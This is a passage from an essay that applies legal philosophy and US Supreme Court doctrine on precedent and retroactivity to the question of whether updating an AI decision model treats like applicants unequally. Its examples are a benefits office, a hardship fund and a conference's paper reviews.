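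Dworkin thought that integrity sometimes requires a court to abandon a line of past decisions to stay faithful to deeper principles. The benefits office's principle is its eligibility rule. When version 2 corrects one of version 1's mistakes, the office applies that rule better than before, so integrity supports the correction.

Integrity is a more serious problem for the hardship fund. Suppose that version 1 gave most weight to whether an applicant had heating, and version 2 gives most weight to debt. The fund has then acted on two different ideas of "serious need". Nobody at the office chose either one, whereas a caseworker who changed her mind about what the phrase means could at least explain why.

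Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, formalized the maxim and found that Dworkin's principle of integrity can be derived from it. They also found that the maxim settles far more cases than most people would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. Anyone who relies on integrity to argue that a version change treats people unequally may have to accept some of those unwanted results.

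The premise is harder to defend when a vendor replaces the model, because the office may have had no say in the update and one could argue that two different deciders, the old model and the new one, made the April and May decisions. The office is still the decider in both months, because it has the legal power to grant benefits, sends the letters and chose to rent the model. The vendor has no such power and knows nothing about these applicants, and a model can't answer for its decisions. Nobody would say that the office had become a different institution if one caseworker resigned in April and another took over in May, and renting a model shouldn't make it easier for the office to disown its decisions than hiring a caseworker does.

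The office is less blameworthy because it didn't choose the change and perhaps didn't know about it. But the woman's complaint is about how the office treated her, and an institution can treat people unequally without meaning to.

### Chance, and whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

The woman also has to show that the update, not chance, caused the different decision. A language model can give two identical applicants different decisions without any update. If version 1 approves a certain form 80% of the time, the chance that two people with that form get different decisions is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If version 2 approves the form 70% of the time, and one person applies before the update and the other after, the chance is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. The update adds only 6 percentage points, so most pairs with different decisions would have occurred without it.

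Under Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, version 1 treats the two people alike because it gives them the same chance of approval. The update breaches the definition only by lowering that chance from 80% to 70%. This seems too lenient on the office, because an eligible applicant is due the benefit, not an 80% chance of it. A lottery can be a fair way to share out scarce places, but nobody at the office decided to hold one. If the model always gives the same form the same answer, version 1 would have approved the woman, so the update caused her refusal.

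The decision may still have been arbitrary without wronging her. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary algorithmic decisions are not a moral concern unless special circumstances apply. One such circumstance is scale. If many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, a person may be arbitrarily shut out of a broad range of opportunities.

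By this argument, an update can hurt some people and help others. If a vendor updates a model that 50 lenders rent, all 50 may refuse a borrower whom the new version rejects. If the lenders had been running several different versions, some might have approved her. Consistency between lenders would make her position worse, even though each lender treated its own customers alike. The update can also help borrowers whom every lender refused under the old version.

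A single benefits office may create this problem by itself. Someone refused by one lender can try another, but if only one office pays a benefit, its refusal can shut her out completely. Bambauer and colleagues compare their concern to the way American courts examine laws that affect fundamental rights, where judges question distinctions between similar people even if no protected group is involved. Their concern weakens the less an algorithm's decision affects somebody's life. On this view, a version change needs a reason if it decides whether a family can pay its rent, but it wrongs nobody if it only alters which film a service recommends.

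### Four updates

The argument is easier to judge when applied to particular updates. The table shows which premise each one strains most.

| Update | Example | Premise under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected defect | Version 1 misread irregular income; version 2 reads it correctly | 3: the version is not a relevant difference |
| Equally accurate model from another random start | Same data, same error rate, different mistakes | 5, and the step from unequal treatment to a wrong |
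| Deliberate change of policy | The income limit rises from £20,000 to £22,000 | 3: the version is not a relevant difference |
| Silent vendor swap | The vendor replaces the model without telling the office | 4: both decisions are acts of one decider |

Suppose that version 1 wrongly refused a self-employed designer in April because it misread her irregular income, and that version 2 approves an identical designer in May. The office now knows better about this kind of applicant, so it has a good reason to depart from the earlier decision. The first designer has a strong complaint, but it is noncomparative, because she was due the money in April whether or not anyone ever fixed the model. The second designer's approval helps the first designer prove the mistake.

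The defect could instead have made version 1 approve ineligible designers, whom version 2 now refuses. A designer refused in May might feel badly treated because her counterpart got the money. Under the weak version of the maxim, the refusal is not unfair to her, because the earlier approval was wrong. If the refusal were unfair, no office could stop making a generous mistake without treating somebody unfairly.

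The argument is strongest when the office retrains its model from another random start and gets the same accuracy. The applicants are alike, the world hasn't changed and the office has learned nothing. This is predictive multiplicity, as in the credit-risk models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from different random seeds. Perry's argument applies directly because the two versions are equally likely to be right when they disagree, so the office should keep following version 1.

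Creel and Hellman's view is the best reply. Version 1 was a random draw, so the woman had no special claim to its answer, and if version 2 had come first she would have had no cause to complain. But once the office has decided the man's case, it can treat her the same way without losing expected accuracy. If it could have kept version 1 just as cheaply, it has no reason to give her for the difference. If the vendor was about to retire version 1, the office had a reason to switch, though that reason had nothing to do with her.

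A deliberate change of policy is easier to defend. If the government raises the income limit to £22,000 from 1 May, an applicant with an income of £21,000 is ineligible in April, and another with the same income is eligible in May. The decisions differ because the rule changed, and the updated model only applies the new rule. The office could have produced the same two decisions by giving a caseworker a new instruction.

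This defence requires that somebody with authority changed the policy. In Guo's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was a much stricter reviewer than Opus 4.6. A conference may decide to accept fewer papers, but one that only switched models hasn't made that decision. If the hardship fund becomes stricter in this way, it can't call the result a policy. It could review the shift and adopt the stricter reading of "serious need" as its stated policy from then on, but that wouldn't justify the refusals it had already issued.

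In a silent swap, the vendor changes the model behind the same name, and the office goes on approving and refusing without knowing. The office is still the decider, for the reasons given above. Its ignorance weakens its defence, because it can't claim that better knowledge justified a change it didn't know about. The new model may be more accurate, but the office has no evidence of that. Perry suggests that a court with no evidence about which of two officials is more likely to be right should treat them as equally likely to be right, which would favour the man's decision and so the woman's approval.

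But she may struggle to prove that a swap took place. The office could resubmit April's forms in May and compare the answers, but it could rule out chance only if it had recorded how often version 1's own answers varied.

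## Whether equality adds anything to the rule being applied

The woman whom the benefits office refused in May relied on the maxim that a decider must treat like cases alike. Some legal scholars think this maxim adds nothing to the rules deciders already apply. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Peter Westen argued that nobody can use the maxim without an outside standard that determines which people are alike. Once a decider has that standard, he argued, it settles what each person should get, so the maxim is superfluous. He wanted people to abandon the rhetoric of equality because he thought it caused confusion and logical errors. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* (2018) lists an earlier work, Kenneth Winston's *On Treating Like Cases Alike* (1974), among those that exposed how nearly empty the maxim is.

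### Why the maxim looks empty

In *Foolish Consistency*, a 1996 article on precedent, Peters explains the reasoning using a statute that lets people practise law if and only if they pass an exam. Suppose X and Y both want a licence.

1. The maxim entitles people in identical situations to identical treatment.
2. X and Y differ in countless ways, so "identical situations" can only mean situations that are identical in the respects that matter for a licence. Height doesn't matter, but the exam result does.
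3. The exam result matters only because the statute makes it the test of who is entitled to a licence.
4. X and Y are therefore in identical situations if the statute entitles both of them to a licence, or neither.

Substituting this into the maxim gives "people who are identically entitled to a licence are identically entitled to a licence", which is true, but an official learns nothing from it.

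A benefits refusal fits this account well. Suppose the income limit is £20,000. In April, version 1 approves a man with an income of £18,000, and in May, version 2 refuses a woman whose form is identical. This is a rule-determined case, so if the versions disagree, one of them has broken the rule. Here version 2 broke it, and the woman can complain that her income is below the limit. Her complaint would be just as strong if the man had never applied.

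If both had an income of £21,000, version 1 would have broken the rule by approving the man, and the rule would give the woman no claim to the same mistaken approval. Comparisons could still be useful as evidence, since an eligible applicant who was refused may first suspect an error when she hears that someone just like her got the money. Peters accepts that talking about equality can help people notice an injustice in this way, even if inequality isn't what makes the treatment unjust.

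### Replies from equality's defenders

*Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* (D'Amato, 1983) points out that a single counterexample would defeat Westen's claim, because the claim is about logic. Erwin Chemerinsky proposed several, which Peters discusses. One comes from an 1886 Supreme Court case in which San Francisco refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant but granted them to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters replies that the city wronged each Chinese applicant by refusing a permit because of ethnicity, which is irrelevant to whether someone should have one. The contrast with the white applicants is only evidence of the injustice.

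Chemerinsky also imagines a law that gives Chicago residents one vote for governor and everyone else in Illinois two. Peters gives much the same answer, that the law burdens Chicagoans because of an irrelevant characteristic. This is less convincing because most voters anywhere have only one vote, and having one is a grievance only when other people have two. Even the right to an equal vote, which a critic could invoke here, is defined by comparing people.

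Burton objected in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* that Westen's method would eliminate rules along with equality. Johnson and Jordan derived Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Dworkin's integrity from their formal version of the maxim. Only tautologies follow from a tautology, so their version must have some content, but it is debatable whether theirs is the maxim Westen attacked. Westen had already told Chemerinsky and D'Amato, in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), that emptiness is part of the meaning of equality.

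### A borderline paper

Kent Greenawalt answered Westen with a case that Hellman describes in *Equality Under the Law* (2014). Identical twins with the same background each commit a burglary and are equally to blame, and it is unclear whether probation or prison is the appropriate sentence. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second twin believes that both deserve prison. Greenawalt argues that this judge still has a reason to choose probation, because the first twin got it. That reason doesn't come from the judge's own view of the proper punishment, so if it is a reason at all, the maxim isn't empty.

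A model update can create a similar situation. Suppose a conference uses a model to select sound papers "of sufficient interest". Version 1 accepts a paper that tests a translation method on Welsh. After an update, version 2 rejects another team's paper, which tests a similar method on Irish and is equally sound and equally modest in interest. Guo's tests showed that updates can shift many such verdicts. The criteria permit either decision on either paper, so this is a discretionary case, and accepting the Welsh paper wasn't a mistake. Because the criteria didn't entitle the Irish team to a place, its only ground for complaint is that the Welsh paper was accepted.

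The Irish team also can't accuse the conference of contradicting itself. Marmor points out that coherence requires a decider to apply reasons consistently. Two different decisions don't breach that requirement if the reasons didn't determine either one.

The Irish team needs the comparison with the Welsh team to explain why it in particular should get a different decision. Peters defines a fully just decision as one that results from all the relevant criteria and no others. The Irish team could therefore complain, without mentioning any other paper, that the date of an update decided the outcome and is irrelevant to the quality of its paper. But when the criteria leave a decision open, something outside them has to settle it, such as a reviewer's mood or a model's random starting parameters. The Welsh team's acceptance depended on the date just as much, so if that dependence is the wrong,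 the conference has wronged both teams.

To help the Irish team, the maxim has to mean more than the tautology that Westen attacked. Peters suggests that equality's defenders really hold what he calls the equality heuristic, under which the mere fact that one person got a certain treatment is a reason to give it to anyone in an identical situation. This isn't a tautology, but it can favour repeating a mistake. Suppose candidate X fails the law exam but gets a licence through a clerical error. Candidate Y gets the same score, and the examiners correctly refuse Y a licence. Under the heuristic, the clerical error is a reason to license Y. Peters rejects the heuristic because he thinks it produces injustice and contradicts itself.

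The weak version of the maxim, described in the previous section, avoids this result because it gives weight only to earlier decisions that were correct, and the decision to license X was not. Accepting the Welsh paper was correct in the sense that the criteria permitted it, so the weak version supports the Irish team. The weak version supports probation for the second twin only if probation was a permissible sentence for the first. The second judge doubts that it was but can't be sure, so has some reason to follow the earlier sentence.

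### A clause that requires earlier decisions to be followed

An organisation can try to settle the matter by writing consistency into its rules. The conference could add the clause "A paper must get the same decision as any earlier paper of equal merit." Once version 1 has accepted the Welsh paper, the clause requires version 2 to accept the Irish paper, which makes the case rule-determined. If version 2 rejects it, the Irish team can complain that the conference broke its own rule. The rules still don't determine the first decision, though, so version 2 must follow a choice that version 1 made for no particular reason.

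In the benefits office, the same clause can conflict with the eligibility rule. If version 1 mistakenly approved the man with an income of £21,000, the eligibility rule requires the office to refuse the woman with the same income, but the clause requires it to approve her. The office has to decide what it means to follow an earlier decision that now looks wrong.

Schauer's account of precedent, the practice by which courts follow earlier decisions, begins with this situation. A decider bound by precedent has to follow an earlier decision even when she thinks it mistaken. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, the precedent has no effect. Schauer's example is Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who dissented when the court protected access to contraception. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), he accepted that decision as binding, although he still disagreed with it, and voted to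 protect access to abortion. Schauer adds that the court's justices have rarely done this, although they have proclaimed the importance of precedent.

The obligation to follow earlier decisions is usually a presumption, so strong enough reasons can override it. England's highest court may have treated its own precedents as absolute until 1966, when it announced that it could depart from them. But Schauer warns that a presumption has no force unless departing from a decision takes better reasons than deciding differently in the first place would have taken.

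The benefits office could express its presumption as a number, for example by departing from version 1's decision only when that decision is at least 80% likely to have been wrong. In the office's comparison of the two versions, 86% of the refusals that version 2 would reverse were wrong, so the office would depart from them. Only half of the approvals that version 2 would reverse were wrong, so it would follow those. With a threshold of 90%, it would follow version 1 in both groups and refuse 60 eligible people for the sake of consistency. If it did whatever version 2 recommended, the clause would have no effect.

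Peters worries that such errors multiply, because a court that follows one wrong decision makes a second, and soon there is a line of them. An automated office could multiply them much faster, because it can decide thousands of identical cases before anybody checks the first.

### Stored decisions

The office could also store its decided cases and have its software search them before asking the model. If a new form is identical to an old one, the software returns the old decision, whichever model version is in use. Schauer thinks exact matches are rare in law. Most cases are alike in some ways and different in others. On his account, a court that follows precedent chooses which differences to ignore, so it decides to treat two cases as alike rather than discovering that they are.

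Somebody therefore has to choose what counts as a match between a new case and one in the store. If the software uses a model to find the most similar earlier case, an update to that model can change which case it finds. Two applicants with slightly different forms, one applying before the update and one after, could then get opposite decisions even though the office hadn't changed anything in the store.

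It is also unclear which later cases a stored decision affects. Standard theories limit a precedent's effect to cases within its holding, the point the court decided. Capps (2026) argues in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that a judge must treat the holding as true and then adjust her other beliefs to fit it, using the rules of Bayesian probability.

Suppose a caseworker at the hardship fund thinks "serious need" is equally likely to have a broad or a narrow meaning. A broken boiler certainly counts under the broad meaning and has a 25% chance of counting under the narrow one. If an earlier decision obliges her to accept that a broken boiler counts, the probability of the broad meaning rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%. A broken cooker counts only under the broad meaning, so the earlier decision raises its chance of qualifying from 50% to 80%, even though that decision didn't cover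 cookers.

Marmor is more cautious about extending a principle to a new kind of case on the grounds that doing so fits earlier rulings. He argues that one or two rulings aren't enough to justify this, because any two that don't contradict each other can be made to fit together under some further assumptions. A store of only a few past decisions would therefore leave a new model version a lot of freedom in cases that don't exactly match any of them.

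### Narrower rules

A rule can also leave less discretion. The hardship fund could replace "serious need" with "no working heating between November and March". If two versions then disagreed about identical requests, one of them would have broken the rule, and a wrongly refused applicant could challenge the refusal just by showing that her boiler didn't work.

But narrower rules exclude relevant facts. Hellman gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16. If the purpose is to keep immature drivers off the road, a mature 15-year-old is relevantly like a mature 17-year-old, but only the older one may drive. The fund would likewise turn away a family without a cooker, even if its need was as serious as that of a family without heating. Schauer is more willing to accept this kind of rule. A pass/fail exam gives the same grade to excellent and barely adequate students, and he thinks there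 are often good reasons for that.

Some vagueness would also remain, since a boiler might work for two hours a day. Marmor notes that criminal law tries to avoid this problem by treating a borderline act as if it were not an offence. The conference could similarly reject every borderline paper, but its reviewers would still disagree about which papers were borderline.

### Redundant or restated

The table shows what a person who gets the worse decision can say under each kind of rule.

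| Rule | Possible complaint | Does it depend on somebody else's treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit | "My income is below the limit." | No |
| "Sufficient interest" | "You accepted an equally good paper." | Yes |
| "Sufficient interest", with the clause | "You broke the clause, because you accepted an equally good paper." | Yes |
| "No working heating" | "My boiler is broken." | No |

A narrower rule makes equality redundant in the cases it settles. The clause is harder to classify.

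Somebody who agrees with Westen would say that the clause gives the Irish team a right, that the team needs no further principle, and that without the clause it has lost nothing it was due. The conference can also justify the clause without mentioning equality, because the clause helps authors predict decisions and gives prejudiced reviewers less room to act on their prejudice. Peters thinks that benefits like these are the only good reasons for following earlier decisions, and that they never justify a decision that is unjust overall. Schauer's account supports part of this view. If precedent mostly makes courts treat different cases as though they were the same, the maxim that like cases should be treated alike can't be its main justification, and he points instead to stability, predictability and the coherence of the law.

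The best argument against Westen is that nobody can apply the clause to the Irish paper without knowing what happened to the Welsh one, whereas an official can apply the exam rule to Y without knowing anything about X. Westen turns "alike" into an entitlement that each person has separately, but the entitlement under the clause depends on how the conference treated somebody else. The clause therefore restates the demand for equal treatment as a rule.

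Predictability doesn't seem to explain all of the clause's appeal either. Suppose nobody relied on version 1's decisions and nobody suspects bias. Before rejecting the Irish paper, the conference notices that it accepted the equally good Welsh paper. Many people would see that as a reason to accept the Irish paper too, although Peters could answer that these people are used to cases where such a difference is a sign of bias.

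If equality is a reason to accept a paper, it can't be a very strong one, because a conference with room for ten more papers can't accept 40 that are all as good as the Welsh one.

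## How courts treat people on either side of a change of rule

When legislatures and courts change rules, people with identical cases can fall on different sides of the change. The US Supreme Court has dealt with this for more than a century. Its rulings wouldn't bind a British benefits office, and none of those below concerns an AI model, but we can test their reasoning on the office's update. Several of the rulings rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

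### Laws that start on a date

Before 1903, a New Yorker couldn't stop somebody who had taken and owned her photograph from using it in an advertisement. That year, a statute made it a crime to use a living person's portrait for advertising without written consent, and allowed the person to sue. New York's highest court read the statute as covering only photographs taken after it came into force, so advertisers could keep using earlier portraits without consent, even ones identical to portraits the statute protected.

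In *Sperry & Hutchinson Co. v. Rhodes* (1911), a company had used a woman's portrait without her consent. The portrait was taken after a New York statute restricted such use. The company lost in the New York courts and argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the statute took away its property. The Court rejected this argument because the photograph was made when the law already limited its uses. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes also addressed the difference between earlier and later photographs, which had been raised in argument. He wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment does not forbid "statutes and statutory changes to have a beginning", even though people's rights then depend on the date. Otherwise a legislature could change a rule only by also changing it for everything that had already happened.

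A cut-off date can still be unconstitutional if it has no public purpose. In 1933 New York set minimum prices for milk that dealers sold to shops in New York City, but let dealers without a well-known brand charge one cent a quart less. The next year it limited this discount to dealers who had been in business since 10 April 1933. Mayflower Farms had no well-known brand and had started trading that autumn. It kept charging the lower price, and the state refused it a licence.

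In *Mayflower Farms v. Ten Eyck* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the cut-off. Justice Owen Roberts found nothing in the record to explain it. He accepted that a law licensing doctors may exempt those already in practice, and that a zoning law may exempt existing buildings, because such laws protect the public. The milk law only gave an economic advantage to whoever was trading on an arbitrary date. It also kept newcomers out, since nobody could sell an unknown brand at the same price as a famous one.

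Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented, and two colleagues joined him. He argued that established dealers would lose the money they had invested and the experience they had gained, while a newcomer could weigh the costs before starting. In his view, the legislature had to draw the line somewhere, and judges should accept its choice unless it was plainly irrational. The Court later moved towards Cardozo's position. In *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), for example, it upheld an exemption for street vendors who had worked in the city's French Quarter for at least eight years.

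The benefits office would create a similar cut-off if it used version 2 for new claims but kept version 1 for renewing old ones. For years, two people with identical forms could get different decisions on the same day. By Roberts's reasoning, the office would need a public purpose for this. Cardozo's dissent suggests that the purpose could be to protect existing recipients, who may have signed leases they can afford only with the benefit.

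### Cases still open when the rule changes

When a court changes a rule, it also has to decide what happens to people whose cases are already under way. The leading American decision concerns peremptory challenges, which let each side in a criminal trial remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. Under a 1965 precedent, a black defendant who wanted to prove racial discrimination had to show a pattern of prosecutors removing black jurors over many trials, not just his own. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court abandoned that requirement. If the removals at a single trial suggested a racial motive, the prosecutor now had to give a neutral explanation.

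Randall Griffith went on trial for robbery about three months after James Batson, in the same Kentucky court and with the same prosecutor. The prosecutor removed four of the five potential black jurors, and a random draw removed the fifth. The jury convicted Griffith, and he got 20 years. His request for a hearing was pending at the Supreme Court when it decided Batson's case.

In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that isn't yet final, even if the rule breaks clearly with the past. A conviction becomes final when the defendant has run out of appeals and can no longer ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Since 1965, the Court had decided whether a new rule applied to earlier cases by weighing the rule's purpose, how far the police and courts had relied on the old rule, and how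 much disruption the change would cause. Under that approach, defendants like Griffith, whose cases weren't yet final, almost never benefited from a new rule that broke clearly with the past.

Justice Harry Blackmun gave two reasons. First, judges make new rules only by deciding particular cases, so they act as legislators if they apply a rule to one defendant and then ignore it in similar cases before them. Second, he thought it unequal and unfair for Batson alone to benefit when chance had determined that the Court took his case before Griffith's.

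Justice Byron White replied in dissent that the majority had only moved the line between defendants who were treated differently. Two defendants with the same complaint would still get different treatment if one had finished his appeals and the other hadn't, a difference that could depend on how fast their courts worked. He compared this to helping only defendants whose surnames begin with S. To answer White's objection, the majority needs a reason beyond equality for treating a final case differently from an open one.

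American courts don't always treat open cases alike either. Haddad's *Cruel Timing* (2016) describes two defendants in Indiana whose convictions rested partly on unsworn statements that witnesses had made outside court. In 1991 the state's highest court ruled such statements inadmissible and reversed one man's conviction. Months later, a lower court upheld the other man's 80-year sentence. *Griffith* didn't apply to his case because the new rule came from state law. Haddad found that most state courts refuse to apply new procedural rules based on state law to open appeals, and argues that this breaches the equality principle in *Griffith*. The exception is large because state and local prosecutors bring five to six million cases a year, while federal prosecutors bring about 60,000.

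### Cases already closed

An Illinois prosecutor used all ten of his peremptory challenges to remove black jurors from the trial of a black man named Teague, and said he was trying to balance men and women. An all-white jury convicted Teague of attempted murder and other crimes, and the conviction became final in 1983, two and a half years before *Batson*. Teague then turned to habeas corpus, a procedure that lets prisoners challenge their detention after their ordinary appeals have ended. He asked the court to apply *Batson* to his case and to adopt a new rule that the jury itself, not just the pool it came from, should reflect the community.

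In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court refused both requests. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices on the general question, concluded that new rules of criminal procedure normally don't apply to convictions already final. She argued that criminal law deters people less if its judgments are never settled, and that states shouldn't have to keep defending trials that met the standards of their day. Habeas corpus gives courts an incentive to follow the law, and checking whether they followed the law in force at the time is enough for that purpose.

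O'Connor wanted prisoners in the same position to be treated equally. If the Court announced Teague's proposed rule in his case, it would have to apply the rule to him while denying it to others in his position. She thought this was unfair, so she argued that the Court should not announce a new rule in such a case unless everyone in that position could use it. As a result, Teague and the other prisoners were treated alike, and none of them got the new rule.

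She allowed two exceptions. A prisoner could benefit from a new rule that the state may not punish what he did at all, or from a new procedure so basic that convictions are much less likely to be accurate without it. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court abolished the second exception because it had never found a new procedure that qualified in 32 years. The case concerned a new requirement that juries be unanimous. According to the ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules*, the decision affected as many as 1,500 Louisiana prisoners convicted by divided juries.

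States may be more generous in their own courts. Ho (2021), in *Finality, Comity, and Retroactivity in Criminal Procedure*, argues that the US Supreme Court gives finality too much weight, and shows that the outcome can depend on when a state treats a case as closed. Arizona's highest court reviewed James McKinney's death sentence afresh in 2018, after newer rulings had required juries to make the key findings. McKinney asked for a jury, but the US Supreme Court refused because Arizona classed the review as separate from his original appeal. Ho points out that he would have been entitled to a jury in a state that classed the same review as a reopened appeal.

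### Final, pending and future cases

These decisions divide people into three groups, and the benefits office's applicants fit the same pattern.

| Group | Does the new rule apply? | Main reason | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Usually not | Settled decisions should stay settled | Refused in April and too late to appeal |
| Pending | Yes, for new federal rules in criminal cases | Judges should apply current law and treat like cases alike | Refused in April with an appeal still open |
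| Future | Yes | A rule may have a beginning | Applies in May, after the update |

Version 1 wrongly refused 60 eligible people whom version 2 would approve. Suppose 12 of them have appeals pending when the office updates its model. If the office followed the courts' pattern, it would use version 2 to decide the 12 appeals and approve them all. It would leave the other 48 refusals in place, and in May it would approve 60 new applicants with the same details. White's objection applies here too, because if the office had worked faster and rejected six of the appeals before the update, only six of the April applicants would have benefited.

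The pattern is harder to defend for people who applied in April and haven't had a decision yet. The reasoning in *Griffith* would support using version 2 for all of them, because judges should decide open cases according to their best current understanding of the law. But version 2 is better only on average. When it refuses someone version 1 would have approved, it is right half the time, so the office has no "best current understanding" of those applications until a person looks at them.

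### Reasons for changing a policy

Government agencies change their policies more often than courts overturn precedents, and American law requires them to give reasons when they do. Federal law bans indecent language on radio and television. For many years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, generally didn't act against a single swear word used only for emphasis. In 2004 it announced that it could act against one. It then applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It found both indecent but didn't penalise Fox.

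An appeals court set the findings aside and required the FCC to explain why the reasons for the old policy no longer held and why the new one served the law at least as well. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), five justices ruled that the law didn't require that much explanation. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency normally has to show that it knows it is changing its position, and must have good reasons for the new one, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts facts it had found earlier, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The FCC also hadn't penalized Fox, so Fox couldn't claim that it had been punished without warning.

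Expecting a favourable decision doesn't by itself count as heavy reliance. In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected flavoured e-cigarettes on criteria that didn't match its earlier guidance. A lower court had called this a "surprise switcheroo". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports that the justices unanimously found no unlawful change. They also held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion doesn't create a serious reliance interest. As the National Law Review explains, the lower court had treated vague guidance full of caveats as a firm position.

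If the benefits office were a US federal agency, it could probably justify a planned update under *Fox*, because it knows that it is changing models and its tests show that version 2 makes fewer mistakes. The *Fox* standard is lower than Perry's, which would require evidence about the kind of applicant in dispute. An applicant who had only hoped for version 1's answer would have little chance of proving reliance.

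A change of model is much harder to justify when the vendor makes it without telling the office. Scalia treated the FCC's deliberate change as sufficient evidence that it believed the new policy was better. An office that doesn't know its model has changed has no such belief. The same is true of the hardship fund if version 2 starts to give more weight to debt and nobody notices. Under *Fox*, an agency may not abandon a policy without acknowledging the change.

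Even so, the office could reply that it hasn't changed its policy. Its published criteria still read "serious need". The FCC had announced its new policy in an official order, but nobody at the office wrote down that debt now counts for more. *Fox* doesn't settle whether a shift in a model's weights is a change of policy. If it isn't, an agency could avoid having to give reasons by leaving its written criteria vague and letting the model fill them in.

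### Limits of the comparison

The analogy with *Teague* is weakest for the office's plain mistakes. O'Connor defined a new rule as one that precedent didn't dictate when the conviction became final. Under *Teague*, prisoners can still rely on old rules after that point, though other procedural barriers may stop them. The self-employed designer is also relying on an old rule, because the eligibility rule already entitled her to the money when version 1 wrongly refused her in April.

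O'Connor's sympathy for states whose trials had met the standards of their day doesn't help the office either, because its refusal of the designer never met the standard. But O'Connor also cited older civil cases in which a wrong judgment remained binding unless a higher court reversed it on appeal. The office could use that argument to keep the designer's case closed, but its only justification would be the value of settled decisions.

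A changed verdict in the hardship fund is more like a new rule, because the criteria permitted the April refusal when the office made it. But when a court announces a new rule, it explains its reasoning, so other people can argue about whether the rule covers them. A model's parameters contain no such explanation. Someone whose appeal is still open can ask the office to run version 2 on her file, but she can't easily find out what standard it applies or argue that the standard is wrong.

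The legal duties also apply only to the public sector. The Fourteenth Amendment binds states, and the statute behind *Fox* binds federal agencies. A private bank can normally update its credit model without satisfying either, even if it then refuses a borrower identical to one it approved the day before.

Discrimination statutes bind many companies, but they only protect people from unequal treatment based on particular traits. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers traits such as race, religion, sex and age, but not the date of an application. If a bank's new model version refused far more women than the old one, a woman might have a claim, and comparing the two versions could help her prove it. But her claim would be about sex, so a man whom the old version would have approved and the new one refused couldn't use it.

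## What is owed to people affected by an update

An applicant who complains of unequal treatment compares herself with somebody else. A person who relied on the old version has a different complaint. She formed a habit or made a plan because of how version 1 behaved, and the update made that habit or plan work to her disadvantage. She could have this complaint even if the benefits office had no other applicants.

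### Staff who learned the old model's mistakes

The staff who use a model often have the most opportunity to rely on it. A caseworker who has seen version 1 make mistakes on irregular incomes learns to check self-employed people's files and accept the model's answer on the rest. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how an update affects such habits.

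Hired online workers played a game in which each labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, but they could learn the pattern in Marvin's mistakes. For example, Marvin might be wrong on every blue square. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but took time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

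At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who always accepted its answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, while one who had learned to compute for blue squares would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents. After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. For another, it narrowed, for example to small blue squares, so workers could safely keep their old habits. A third group got an update that introduced mistakes on objects Marvin used to get right.

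Workers in the third group did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, while updates without new mistakes improved results. For example, suppose the updated Marvin makes no mistakes on blue squares. A worker who keeps her old habit still computes for blue squares, which are 20% of objects. She accepts right answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, so she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, down from 3.2.

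The workers recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of each choice immediately. A caseworker who wrongly refuses somebody may not hear about it for months, if ever, so she would probably take longer to adjust. But she knows the eligibility rules and can spot some mistakes by reading the form, which the workers in the experiment couldn't do. The experiment shows that a more accurate model can make its users less accurate, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be in an office.

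### Update opacity

Staff would adjust faster if they knew what had changed. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for when even experts can't tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. An office that has both versions can easily discover that they disagree about a file, but discovering why is much harder.

Common explanation tools don't help much because they describe one version at a time. They might show that version 2 refused an applicant mainly because of her irregular income, but not why the same income mattered less in version 1. Hatherley considers tools that would compare the two versions, and "update cards" on which a developer would list changes in a model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. He has reservations about both. Explanation tools only approximate a model's reasoning, so they can make a bad answer look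 well founded. Update cards describe the model in general, so they may not help with an individual case. If a developer updates the model every other day, nobody will have time to write or read the cards.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds without explaining why, and nobody demands a special remedy for that. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about why they changed their minds, that a model can affect millions of decisions at once, and that users tend to trust automated advice too much. He accepts that unexplained changes do harm whether they come from people or models. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, guidance on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors came to distrust it.

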